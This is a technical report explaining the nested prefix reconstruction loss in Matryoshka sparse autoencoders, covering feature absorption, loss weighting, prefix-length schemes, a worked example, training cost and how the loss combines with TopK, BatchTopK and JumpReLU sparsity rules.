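# The nested prefix reconstruction loss in Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

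## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts a person can read. The Matryoshka SAE, a variant from December 2024, is named after the Russian nesting dolls. Its parts have a fixed order, and its training loss adds up the errors from reconstructing the original state with only the first few parts, then the first few hundred, and so on up to the whole set. Researchers developed it because ordinary SAEs can lose general concepts when more parts are added past a certain size.

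### What an SAE computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. A single number in that list is usually hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2023) describe one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They propose that this happens because of superposition, in which the model represents more features (properties of the text, such as "this is Korean") than it has neurons, each with its own direction in the space of activations. An activation vector is then roughly a sum of the directions for the features present at that point in the text.

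An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. For an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $D$ latents, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function $\sigma$, which leaves no entry negative and sets most of them to zero. The result $f(x)$ has one entry per latent, and latent $i$ is active, or "fires", when $f_i(x) > 0$. The second equation is the decoder. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the bias plus the sum of $f_i(x)\,d_i$ over the active latents. $D$ is usually much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors.

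Two quantities describe how well this works. One is the squared reconstruction error, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. The other is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. Low error alone would be worthless, because with more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum, nearly all of them meaningless. Insisting on few active latents narrows the choice. The two goals conflict, though. For a given training method and dictionary size, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note, one typically cannot make the code sparser without losing fidelity. The usual training loss therefore has the form

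$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux},$$

where $S$ penalises dense codes, $\lambda$ sets the price of density, and the optional auxiliary loss trains latents that have stopped firing.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, compare four sparsity rules that recur in this literature. The L1 penalty sets $S$ to the sum of the activations. It is easy to optimise, but it penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so latents activate more weakly than they should. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each input. BatchTopK keeps the K × B largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so each input uses K latents on average but can use more or fewer; in one SAE the count ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.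 JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes activations below it and leaves those above it unchanged, with a penalty on L0 itself. The experimenter cannot set L0 directly and has to try different values of $\lambda$ to reach the desired sparsity.

### Why a larger dictionary can lose general concepts

Adding latents to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lowers its training loss, but Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that larger SAEs often do worse on the tasks people want them for, such as detecting a named concept in a model's activations. The problem arises with nested features. For example, "punctuation" is present whenever "comma" is, but can also be present without it, so "punctuation" is the parent feature and "comma" is the child.

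Suppose the model represents a comma as a "punctuation" direction plus a "comma" direction. A dictionary with room for only one latent here will use it for something close to punctuation in general. A larger dictionary has room for separate comma, period and question mark latents. If it also kept the general latent, every punctuation mark would need two active latents. Training can reduce this to one, with the same reconstruction, by adding the punctuation direction to each of the three specific decoder directions and dropping the general latent. This is called feature splitting. The dictionary still contains the information about punctuation, spread across three decoder vectors, but no latent fires on punctuation in general, so a researcher looking for that concept among the latents will not find it.

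Bussmann and colleagues cite an estimate that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts the smaller SAE already captured, but more sparsely.

Whether feature splitting is a problem depends on what the user wants. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a small one. They don't regard this as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to recognise and a user might prefer either version. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives a more worrying example. The example uses data from a mixture of two Gaussian clouds, with the number of true features fixed at two. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents gets a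 lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. Splitting can therefore lower the loss even when there is no finer distinction to find, so a split latent doesn't prove that the model contains one.

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some inputs where it should. Suppose one latent represents "starts with E" and another represents the word "elephant". Both should fire on "elephant", but the second makes the first redundant because "elephant" always starts with E. Training can add the "starts with E" direction to the elephant latent's decoder vector and switch the general latent off for that word. One active latent again replaces two, without making reconstruction worse. The general latent now represents "starts with E, except elephant", but its strongest activations don't reveal the exception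 because they show only words that start with E.

Chanin and colleagues put this into algebra. Let $e$ be the "starts with E" direction and $c$ the "elephant" direction, both of length one and at right angles. The activation vector is $e$ on other E-words and $e + c$ on "elephant". Now take a two-latent SAE without biases and let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 set the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on "elephant" |
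|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | $e - \delta c$ | $e$ | $1 - \delta$ |
| Elephant latent | $c$ | $c + \delta e$ | $1$ |

On "elephant" the decoder returns $(1-\delta)e + c + \delta e$, which equals $e + c$ for every $\delta$. On other E-words only the general latent fires, and the reconstruction is also exact. But the sum of activations on "elephant" is $2 - \delta$, so if that word makes up a share $p$ of the inputs, full absorption lowers the expected L1 penalty by $p$ compared with no absorption. At $\delta = 1$ the general latent does not fire on "elephant", and the number of active latents drops from two to one.

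Shi and colleagues stress that the proof compares solutions within one family, under idealised assumptions, and does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The family lets the elephant latent's decoder vector grow longer, which isn't allowed in many L1-trained SAEs, but this matters little here because the sum still falls, from 2 to about 1.41, when the columns are rescaled to length one. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in training. Their four-latent SAE, trained on artificial data with four features, recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared only in that pair.

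It also appears in real models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that tracks "starts with S" fairly well but does not activate on the token "short". A different latent, specific to "short", activates instead. To check that this second latent carries the spelling information, they set it to zero and found that the model's preference for the correct first letter fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's decoder vector.

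The same team then measured absorption in hundreds of SAEs. They trained a linear classifier to read a token's first letter from the activations, and counted how often the first-letter latents missed a token that the classifier got right while a single, more specific latent supplied the first-letter information instead. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Chanin and colleagues think the measured rates are too low, because the measure ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the general latent still fires weakly. Shi and colleagues object that the measure depends on hand-set thresholds, has no estimated false-positive rate and covers only first-letter spelling. The trend with dictionary size is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

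Bussmann and colleagues show how dictionary size affects one concept in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The closest match in an SAE with 1,000 latents does not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own latents in the larger SAE.

Later theory suggests that these problems extend beyond first-letter features and the L1 penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionary learning recovers features stably when switching one of them off leaves the range of the others unchanged. Parent and child features break that condition by definition, because when "starts with E" is off, "elephant" must be off too.

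### Training general latents without the specific ones

A researcher could avoid choosing a dictionary size by training a series of SAEs, small ones for general concepts and large ones for details. This takes a lot of compute, and the researcher would still have to decide how to combine them. Small dictionaries also have a problem called feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

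The alternative is to change the loss. *C²R* (2026) traces both splitting and absorption to sparsity objectives that treat each input separately, and adds a term that encourages consistent use of latents across inputs. The Matryoshka SAE changes the reconstruction error instead. In the example above, absorption adds no reconstruction error only because the elephant latent is always there to supply the missing direction. The remedy is to train the general latent without the elephant latent some of the time. On the word "elephant", the general latent alone then leaves a squared error of 1 if it fires fully and 2 if it does not fire, so the loss now penalizes absorption. The nested loss applies this to the whole dictionary by summing the reconstruction errors of several prefixes, where a prefix is the first *n* latents in the order.

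The argument holds only if the general latent comes earlier in the order than the specific one, with the end of some prefix between them. If the elephant latent comes first, it is available whenever the general latent is, and the loss again does not penalize absorption. Early latents count towards more of the summed errors than late ones, so it is plausible that training will put broadly useful latents first. But "broadly useful" could mean either that a latent fires often or that it covers many cases. A latent for the word "the" fires very often but covers a single case, while a latent for "names of rivers" fires rarely and covers many. Evidence that training sorts latents by firing frequency is therefore not yet evidence that it sorts them by generality.

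Two groups developed the method independently. Noa Nabeshima published it in December 2024, and Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda followed within a week, under the same name. Both drew on Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 method from Kusupati and colleagues that trains representations to remain useful when cut short. Nabeshima also credited nested dropout, a 2014 method from Rippel, Gelbart and Adams for learning ordered representations. Nabeshima chose the prefix lengths at random during training, while the other group fixed them in advance. Bussmann, Nabeshima and Nanda later wrote *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* with Adam Karvonen. The paper covers both versions and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025.

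## The nested loss, step by step

The nested loss starts from the ordinary SAE reconstruction and cuts it short. If only the first $m$ latents contribute, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}_m = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Training then minimises a weighted sum of the errors at several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\,\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

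$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths, $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_J$. The longest, $m_J$, equals $D$, the size of the whole dictionary. A level is one prefix length together with its squared error, so the loss has $J$ levels. The level weight $\beta_m \ge 0$ sets how much the error at prefix length $m$ counts. The auxiliary loss is the same as in an ordinary SAE and is added once, with weight $\alpha$, regardless of the number of levels.

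Bussmann and colleagues write the loss without weights. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, multiply each level's term by a coefficient $\beta$ so that some levels can count more than others. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, call the same factor $c_m$. An SAE that uses a sparsity penalty instead of TopK or BatchTopK also needs a penalty term in the loss. These two papers put that term in different places, and the worked example below shows that the choice matters.

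When every $\beta_m$ equals 1, the formula is the standard Matryoshka loss. When every weight except the last is zero, only the squared error of the whole dictionary remains, and the result is an ordinary SAE. Intermediate settings interpolate between the two. If the inner levels (all those shorter than $D$) instead get very large weights, the outer errors have almost no influence on the early latents. Chanin and colleagues treat this limit as equivalent to a stop-gradient, which keeps the error of a larger level from changing the latents of smaller ones. Which weighting works best has to be determined from the training runs on language models.

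### What the levels share

A Matryoshka SAE with five levels is a single SAE. The encoder runs once on $x$, and latent $i$ has the same activation $f_i(x)$ and decoder direction $d_i$ at every level that includes it. The levels differ only in where the sum over latents stops.

This sharing lets the loss act on absorption. If the "starts with E" latent does not fire on "elephant" in the full dictionary, it does not fire in the short prefixes either, and there its absence increases the reconstruction error. If the SAEs were trained separately, a small one could have a latent that fires on "elephant" while its counterpart in a large one did not, because each SAE's loss would depend only on its own latents.

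The levels also share the decoder bias $b_{dec}$. In an ordinary SAE, the best bias is the average of what the latents leave unexplained. For example, Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on two independent features, the second of which fired with probability 0.2. The latent learned the first feature, and the bias learned the direction of the second at a strength of 0.2.

In the nested loss a single bias has to serve every level. Let $s_m$ be the combined contribution of the first $m$ latents. If the activations and decoder directions stay fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

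$$b_{dec} = \frac{\sum_{m} \beta_m\,\mathbb{E}[x - s_m]}{\sum_{m} \beta_m},$$

a weighted average, over the levels, of the mean leftover at each. Short prefixes leave more unexplained than long ones. The bias can therefore drift towards features that only the later latents represent, and the full reconstruction then has to correct for that drift. With equal weights and five levels, the full dictionary has only a fifth of the say in where the bias ends up.

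### The algorithm

Computing each $\hat{x}_m$ from scratch would repeat a lot of work, because every prefix contains all the shorter ones. The reconstruction from 6,144 latents is the reconstruction from 2,048 plus the contributions of the next 4,096. An implementation can therefore keep one running reconstruction and record its error each time it reaches the end of a prefix:

```
f     = sparsify(encode(x))        # once, for all D latents
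out   = b_dec                      # reconstruction from no latents
total = 0
start = 0
for m in lengths:                  # increasing; the last one is D
    out   = out + sum of f[i] * d[i] for i = start+1 ... m
    total = total + beta[m] * squared_error(x, out)
    start = m
return total + alpha * aux_loss
```

On the first pass through the loop, `out` holds the bias plus the first group of latents, and the algorithm records how far that is from $x$. The second pass adds the next group and measures the distance again. After the last pass, `out` is the ordinary SAE reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues publish a listing that follows this pattern, with every weight equal to 1 and the auxiliary term omitted for brevity.

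`out` carries over from one pass to the next, so its gradient does too. The error at the last level therefore adjusts the decoder directions of all the latents, including the earliest ones. The stop-gradient variant prevents this by treating `out` as a constant at the start of each pass.

SAELens, a software library for training SAEs, has a shorter version in its documentation (*Creating Custom SAE Architectures*). This version takes the ordinary TopK loss, including its auxiliary term, and adds one unweighted squared error for each inner prefix. It decodes each prefix separately instead of keeping a running sum. It also applies TopK again inside each prefix, so a latent that misses the top K in the full dictionary can still be active in a short prefix, where it is ranked against fewer latents. This changes the loss itself, because a latent's activation can now differ between levels.

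The nested loss is used only during training. SAELens saves the result as an ordinary TopK SAE, with the usual encoder and decoder equations. The user gains only the option of running a prefix of the trained dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) points out that someone with little compute can do this because, with BatchTopK's fixed threshold, each latent's activation no longer depends on the others.

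### Summing or averaging the levels

An implementation might average the level errors instead of summing them, by setting every $\beta_m$ to $1/J$. Bussmann and colleagues define the loss as a plain sum, but when they compare weightings, they describe the equal weights of a three-level SAE as a third each.

Whether the reconstruction errors are summed or averaged matters because the loss usually contains other terms. Averaging over $J$ levels divides the reconstruction part by $J$, so if $\alpha$ stays fixed, the auxiliary loss counts $J$ times as much relative to reconstruction. With five levels, averaging at a given $\alpha$ has the same minimiser as summing at $5\alpha$. A sparsity penalty that enters the loss once also becomes five times as strong relative to reconstruction, so the SAE will end up sparser than it would with summing at the same $\lambda$. If the loss contained only reconstruction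 errors, the choice would hardly matter, because dividing the whole loss by five doesn't change which dictionary minimises it, and Adam, the optimiser that Bussmann and colleagues used, adapts its step size to the scale of the gradients.

Summing has a related problem when the number of levels changes. Going from three levels to ten with $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ fixed also weakens the terms they weight relative to reconstruction, which could explain some of the difference between the two SAEs.

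The squared norm in the formula and the SAELens code both sum the squared differences over all $n$ coordinates of the activation vector. The listing by Bussmann and colleagues takes the mean over coordinates instead, which makes the loss at every level smaller by a factor of $n$. This doesn't change the balance between levels, but a value of $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ copied from one codebase to the other could be off by a factor in the thousands.

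### Fixed and random prefix lengths

In the fixed form, the experimenter chooses the prefix lengths before training and keeps them. For their main experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 latents with five levels:

| Prefix length | Latents added at this level | Share of the dictionary | Loss terms that include them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 3% | 5 |
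| 6,144 | 4,096 | 6% | 4 |
| 14,336 | 8,192 | 13% | 3 |
| 30,720 | 16,384 | 25% | 2 |
| 65,536 | 34,816 | 53% | 1 |

Each group is twice the size of the one before, except the last, which is slightly more than twice the size to fill up the dictionary. The right-hand column shows the asymmetry that is supposed to produce an order. The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, while more than half of the dictionary affects only one.

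Other teams have chosen different prefix lengths. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda started at 36,864 latents and repeatedly halved the length, down to 2,304. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a release of trained dictionaries from the *Feature Hedging* team, uses prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The two shortest have far fewer latents than the activation vector has dimensions. The team wanted to see which features an SAE learns first, and 128 latents are few enough to inspect by hand.

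Whatever the fixed prefix lengths are, the loss can sort latents into five groups but does not determine their order within a group. Swapping latents 100 and 2,000 in the table above changes none of the five errors, because every prefix contains either both or neither. The loss also does not discourage absorption between a parent and a child in the same group.

In the random form, the prefix lengths change with every batch. Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used ten prefixes per batch. One was always the full dictionary, and the lengths of the other nine were drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution, in which short lengths are common, long ones are rare and none exceeds $D$. Bussmann and colleagues give an exponent of 0.5 for the same scheme in a toy model.

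The ten prefixes always include the full dictionary because the later latents would otherwise get very little training. A latent affects the loss only when a prefix is long enough to reach it. With an exponent of 0.5, a minimum length of 1 and 25,000 latents, the size of dictionary Nabeshima trained on a small language model, roughly one draw in 380 goes past the midpoint. Even with ten draws per batch, the second half of the dictionary would take part in fewer than 3% of batches, and the last few hundred latents in far fewer. Including the full dictionary puts each latent in at least one term of every batch's loss.

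The random form also fits the general formula. Averaged over many batches, it is equivalent to a loss with a level at every possible length. The full dictionary has a weight of about 1, and each shorter length has a weight of nine times its probability of being chosen in a single draw. The distribution therefore sets the level weights. Peter and Søgaard also tried random lengths, but drew them uniformly between 1 and $D$. Half of their draws went past the midpoint, so the first few latents got much less emphasis than they do with the Pareto distribution.

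Since a random prefix can end anywhere, the order of latents 100 and 2,000 now affects the loss. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda thought that this, along with having fewer settings to choose by hand, might be an advantage over their own fixed groups, but they suspected that fixed lengths would make training more stable. Nabeshima pointed out that absorption can still occur with random prefixes, because a prefix rarely ends exactly between two neighbouring latents. If a parent on its own and the parent with its child are about equally common, the two latents may end up side by side, and the loss would then barely penalise absorption between them. Which scheme gives better dictionaries has to be judged from the language-model experiments.

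Nabeshima's code also re-sorted the latents at every batch, moving those with larger squared activations (weighted by the length of their decoder vectors) towards the front. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda did no sorting and relied on gradient descent to put latents in the right group. Only dictionaries trained without sorting are clean evidence of whether the loss itself produces an order, because sorting by squared activation moves strong and frequent latents to the front regardless of the loss.

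### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the terms of the loss trade off against each other. The calculation is original to this report, but its two probabilities come from a toy model in *Feature Hedging*. A parent feature is present with probability 0.25, and when it is, a child feature is also present with probability 0.2. The parent therefore occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%, and the other 75% of inputs are zero. The parent and child directions, $p$ and $c$, are orthogonal unit vectors. The SAE has two latents, no biases and prefixes of length 1 and 2.

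We can compare two dictionaries. In the hierarchical one, the first latent has direction $p$ and fires whenever the parent is present, and the second has direction $c$ and fires on the child. In the absorbing one, the first latent also has direction $p$ but fires only when the parent occurs alone, and the second has direction $p + c$.

Both reconstruct every input perfectly when they use both latents. With only the first latent, they differ on the 5% of inputs where the child is present. There, as in the elephant example, the squared error is 1 for the hierarchical dictionary and 2 for the absorbing one. Multiplying by 0.05 gives the inner errors:

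| | Inner error (prefix 1) | Full error (prefix 2) | Active latents in prefix 1 | Active latents in prefix 2 (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Absorbing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The full errors are equal, so in an ordinary SAE any penalty on L0 favours the absorbing dictionary. The nested loss adds the inner error, which is 0.05 lower for the hierarchical dictionary.

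The sparsity penalty adds $\lambda$ per active latent. Peter and Søgaard apply it once, to the full set of activations, so the totals are $0.05 + 0.30\lambda$ for the hierarchical dictionary and $0.10 + 0.25\lambda$ for the absorbing one. The hierarchical dictionary has the lower loss when $\lambda$ is below 1. Chanin and colleagues apply the penalty at each level, which counts the first latent's activity twice. The totals become $0.05 + 0.55\lambda$ and $0.10 + 0.45\lambda$, and the hierarchical dictionary has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. Averaging the two errors while applying the penalty once also lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5, for the reason given above.

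A third dictionary, with only the parent latent, has a lower loss than the hierarchical dictionary once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, whether the penalty applies once or at both levels. Above that threshold, the child latent adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. So when the penalty applies once, the hierarchical dictionary has a lower loss than the absorbing one over the entire range in which adding a separate child latent reduces the loss. When the penalty applies at both levels, the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss for $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1, even though a separate child latent would still improve on the parent alone.

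The thresholds depend on the strength of the parent, not on how common the features are. The extra inner error and the extra active latent both occur on exactly the inputs that contain the child, so the child's frequency cancels out of the comparison. If the parent's contribution has length $a$ instead of 1, absorption adds $a^2$ to the inner error per affected input, and the thresholds become $a^2$ and $a^2/2$. The nested loss therefore protects a general feature less when the model represents it faintly, even if that feature is very common.

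The level weight moves the thresholds in a similar way. If the inner level has weight $\beta$, the outer level has weight 1, and the penalty is applied once, the hierarchical dictionary has the lower loss when $\lambda < \beta$. In the version by Chanin and colleagues, $\beta$ multiplies the inner level's sparsity penalty as well as its error, and the condition becomes $\lambda < \beta/(1+\beta)$. Raising $\beta$ helps less in that version because the threshold stays below 1.

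The hierarchical dictionary is better than the absorbing one but isn't optimal. Suppose the first latent's decoder direction tilts slightly towards the child, from $p$ to $p + \tfrac{1}{9}c$, and the second latent supplies the remaining $\tfrac{8}{9}c$ when the child is present. This adds a small error at both levels whenever the parent occurs alone, but reduces the larger inner error on the child. The summed error falls from 0.050 to about 0.044, with the same number of active latents. The tilt is a form of feature hedging, which arises because the first prefix is itself a small dictionary. The nested loss therefore removes the incentive for absorption but introduces a milder incentive for hedging.

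### Training cost

The running sum keeps the extra work modest. Each latent's contribution enters the reconstruction once, as in an ordinary SAE, and the nested loss mainly adds a comparison with $x$ at the end of each prefix. Bussmann and colleagues still measured about 50% more training time with five levels. Nabeshima reported the same increase with ten prefixes, where a naive implementation would have needed ten forward passes per batch.

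Peter and Søgaard got a lower overhead by using a sparse kernel, a routine that skips latents whose activation is zero, so the compute needed for decoding depends on the number of active latents rather than the size of the dictionary. Encoding then takes most of the compute, and the nested loss needs only one encoding step. They write that the time per training step "increases by ≈ 1.25", which in context means that a step takes about 1.25 times as long. They also write that this ratio falls quickly for sparser and larger SAEs. Their SAEs had three levels, so part of the gap between 1.25 and 1.5 may come from the number of levels rather than the kernel.

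A Matryoshka SAE takes a quarter to a half more compute to train than one ordinary SAE of the same size, but less than training a separate SAE for every size. If training compute is proportional to dictionary size, separate SAEs at the three sizes that Peter and Søgaard used (16,384, 32,768 and 65,536) would together take 1.75 times as much as the largest alone, compared with 1.25 times for the nested version. For the five levels that Bussmann and colleagues used, the figures are about 1.8 and 1.5. The saving is smaller than the number of levels might suggest, because the largest SAE accounts for more than half of the separate SAEs' total in both cases.

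## Combining the loss with a sparsity rule

The nested loss determines how reconstruction errors add up, but a separate rule has to keep the number of active latents low. The usual rules all work with several levels. With each one, the designer has to decide whether every level gets its own limit on active latents or all levels share one, a choice that doesn't arise in an ordinary SAE.

### Penalties

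In the worked example, a sparsity penalty at every prefix protected general latents less than did a single penalty on the full set of activations. The choice between these penalties also affects how easily early latents fire.

Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent, all levels have weight 1, and a latent's decoder direction has length one and is at right angles to the others. If the input has strength $z$ in that direction, firing removes $z^2$ from the error at every level that contains the latent. Call the number of those levels $k$. The latent lowers the loss by firing when

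$$k z^2 > \lambda \ \text{ (one penalty)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad k z^2 > k\lambda \ \text{ (a penalty at every prefix)}.$$

With a penalty at every prefix, all latents fire above the same cutoff, $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A single penalty lowers the cutoff to $\sqrt{\lambda/k}$ for a latent that appears in $k$ prefixes. In a five-level SAE, the first group should therefore fire at strengths above $0.45\sqrt{\lambda}$, while the last group fires only above $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Early latents will fire more often than late ones even if they are no more general, so differences in firing frequency across the dictionary partly reflect this difference in cutoffs.

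Most penalty-based versions avoid the discount. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes the loss as a sum of whole SAE losses over random prefixes, so Nabeshima's logarithmic penalty applies at each one. In their toy model, Bussmann and colleagues add an L1 penalty at each of ten sampled prefixes and adjust its strength during training until L0 reaches about 1.23, the true average number of features per input. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which presents a benchmark of artificial data, also includes a penalty at every prefix in its general formula.

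The exception is Peter and Søgaard's single penalty. It probably had no effect on their results, because all their SAEs use TopK, which needs no penalty.

### One budget for all levels

TopK and BatchTopK directly limit the number of active latents. In Bussmann and colleagues' published code, BatchTopK runs once over the whole dictionary, as in an ordinary SAE, and the loss then uses nested prefixes of the result. All the prefixes therefore share one limit on active latents.

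Take a dictionary of six latents with prefixes of length 2, 4 and 6, and a batch of two inputs. With K = 3, BatchTopK keeps the six largest activations in the batch, shown here in bold:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest prefix containing it | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Input A | **2.0** | **0.9** | **1.4** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
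| Input B | **1.7** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | **1.2** | **1.0** |

The three prefixes have 2, 3 and 3 active latents on input A, and 1, 1 and 3 on input B. BatchTopK sets the average number of active latents per input only for the full dictionary. It reserves no places for early latents, so the number active in each shorter prefix depends on which latents it selects.

Now suppose training raises latent 4's activation on input B from 0.8 to 0.95. That activation enters the top six and pushes out latent 2's activation on input A. The shortest prefix loses a latent on input A because a latent outside the prefix fired more strongly on a different input. TopK ranks each input separately, so only another latent's activation on input A could displace latent 2 there. For example, latent 6 could displace it by rising above 0.9 on input A.

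This swap increases the summed loss. If the decoder directions are again orthogonal and of length one, latent 2 removed $0.9^2$ from the error at each of three levels, or 2.43 in total, while latent 4 removes $0.95^2$ at each of two levels, or about 1.81. BatchTopK ranks activations by size, regardless of how many levels a latent serves.

Gradient descent cannot directly correct this. The gradient is computed with the set of active latents held fixed, so the extra error at the shortest prefix does not change latent 4. While latent 2 is inactive on input A, it gets no gradient from the reconstruction of A. It can become active on A again only if training changes it on other inputs where it still fires, or if its competitors weaken.

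The shared budget also determines how much an SAE gains from absorption. When the elephant latent takes over the work of the "starts with E" latent, one place becomes free, and the next-largest activation takes it. Let that activation be $z$, in a latent that belongs to $r$ levels. Let $a$ be the strength of the general feature and $q$ the number of levels that contain the general latent but not the specific one. On each affected input, absorption then adds $qa^2$ to the summed error, while the freed place removes $rz^2$. Keeping the general latent gives the lower loss when

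$$q a^2 > r z^2 .$$

In an ordinary SAE, $q$ is zero, so this comparison always favors absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, the outcome depends on K. A small K excludes strong activations, so $z$ is large and the comparison favors absorption more.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out a similar problem with TopK in general. They expect "yellow shovel" to keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow", but with a fixed K, every added latent forces another one off. A fixed budget can't fully explain the lost latents, because adding adjectives also typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's active latents in Gemma SAEs that have no fixed K. The other types of SAE they tested showed broadly similar trends.

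The SAELens version applies TopK again inside each prefix, which stops late latents from displacing early ones there. On input B, its prefix of length 4 would keep latents 1, 3 and 4, whereas the shared selection keeps only latent 1. However, the short prefix is then trained with weak activations that are absent from the full code, such as latent 3's 0.2.

### A fixed threshold after training

BatchTopK needs a batch to compare against, which is awkward when someone wants to analyse a single sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore use one threshold $\theta$ for all latents:

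$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's activation before the selection. They set $\theta$ from the training data so that the average number of active latents stays at the desired level.

In the table, a threshold of 0.85 keeps the same six activations as BatchTopK. If latent 4 on input B rises to 0.95, it adds a seventh activation and latent 2 stays active. No latent can displace another, because each activation depends only on the input, the latent's own encoder weights and $\theta$.

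This makes a prefix usable as a smaller SAE. A user can delete every latent after position $m$, and the remaining latents will fire exactly as they did in the full dictionary. The smaller SAE will usually have a lower L0 than the full one because it keeps only some of the active latents, though in one trained dictionary the shortest prefix contained about two-thirds of them.

The result has the same form as a JumpReLU SAE with equal thresholds, so the label on a released SAE may not match how it was trained. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, has a page called *20-RES-MATRYOSHKA-DC* for an SAE from *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*. The page lists the architecture as JumpReLU, but the file path identifies it as a BatchTopK SAE.

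Plain TopK does not solve this problem, because applying it to a short prefix alone would keep K latents, usually more than were active there during training. Peter and Søgaard scale K with the prefix length when they evaluate, so if the full dictionary of 65,536 latents uses K = 256, its first 16,384 latents get K = 64. This assumes that active latents are spread evenly over the dictionary. If the first quarter held more than 64 of the 256 active latents, the evaluation would switch some of them off and would not test the code that training optimised.

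### The Gemma Scope 2 recipe

Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) is a public suite of SAEs and related networks for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs combine a Matryoshka loss with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold from the start of training, so there is no shared selection to replace afterward.

The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), *Gemma Scope 2*, gives the rest of the loss as

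$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\bigl(\|f(x)\|_0 - L^*\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active latents and $L^*$ is the target. An ordinary L0 penalty always pushes the count down, whereas this one pushes it towards $L^*$ from either side.

According to McDougall and colleagues, the factor $2/L^*$ makes the gradient at twice the target roughly equal to that of the ordinary penalty. But differentiating the formula shows that the gradient there is four times as large, and that the two are equal at 1.25 times the target. Anyone copying a value of $\lambda$ from an ordinary JumpReLU SAE should allow for the difference.

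A second penalty applies to latents that fire very often. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version removed every latent with a firing frequency above 10%, but they give neither its formula nor its weight. This penalty partly works against the nested loss, because the first prefix needs broad latents, and a broad latent such as one for all punctuation might well fire on more than 10% of tokens. The frequency curve of these SAEs therefore reflects both the penalty and the nested loss.

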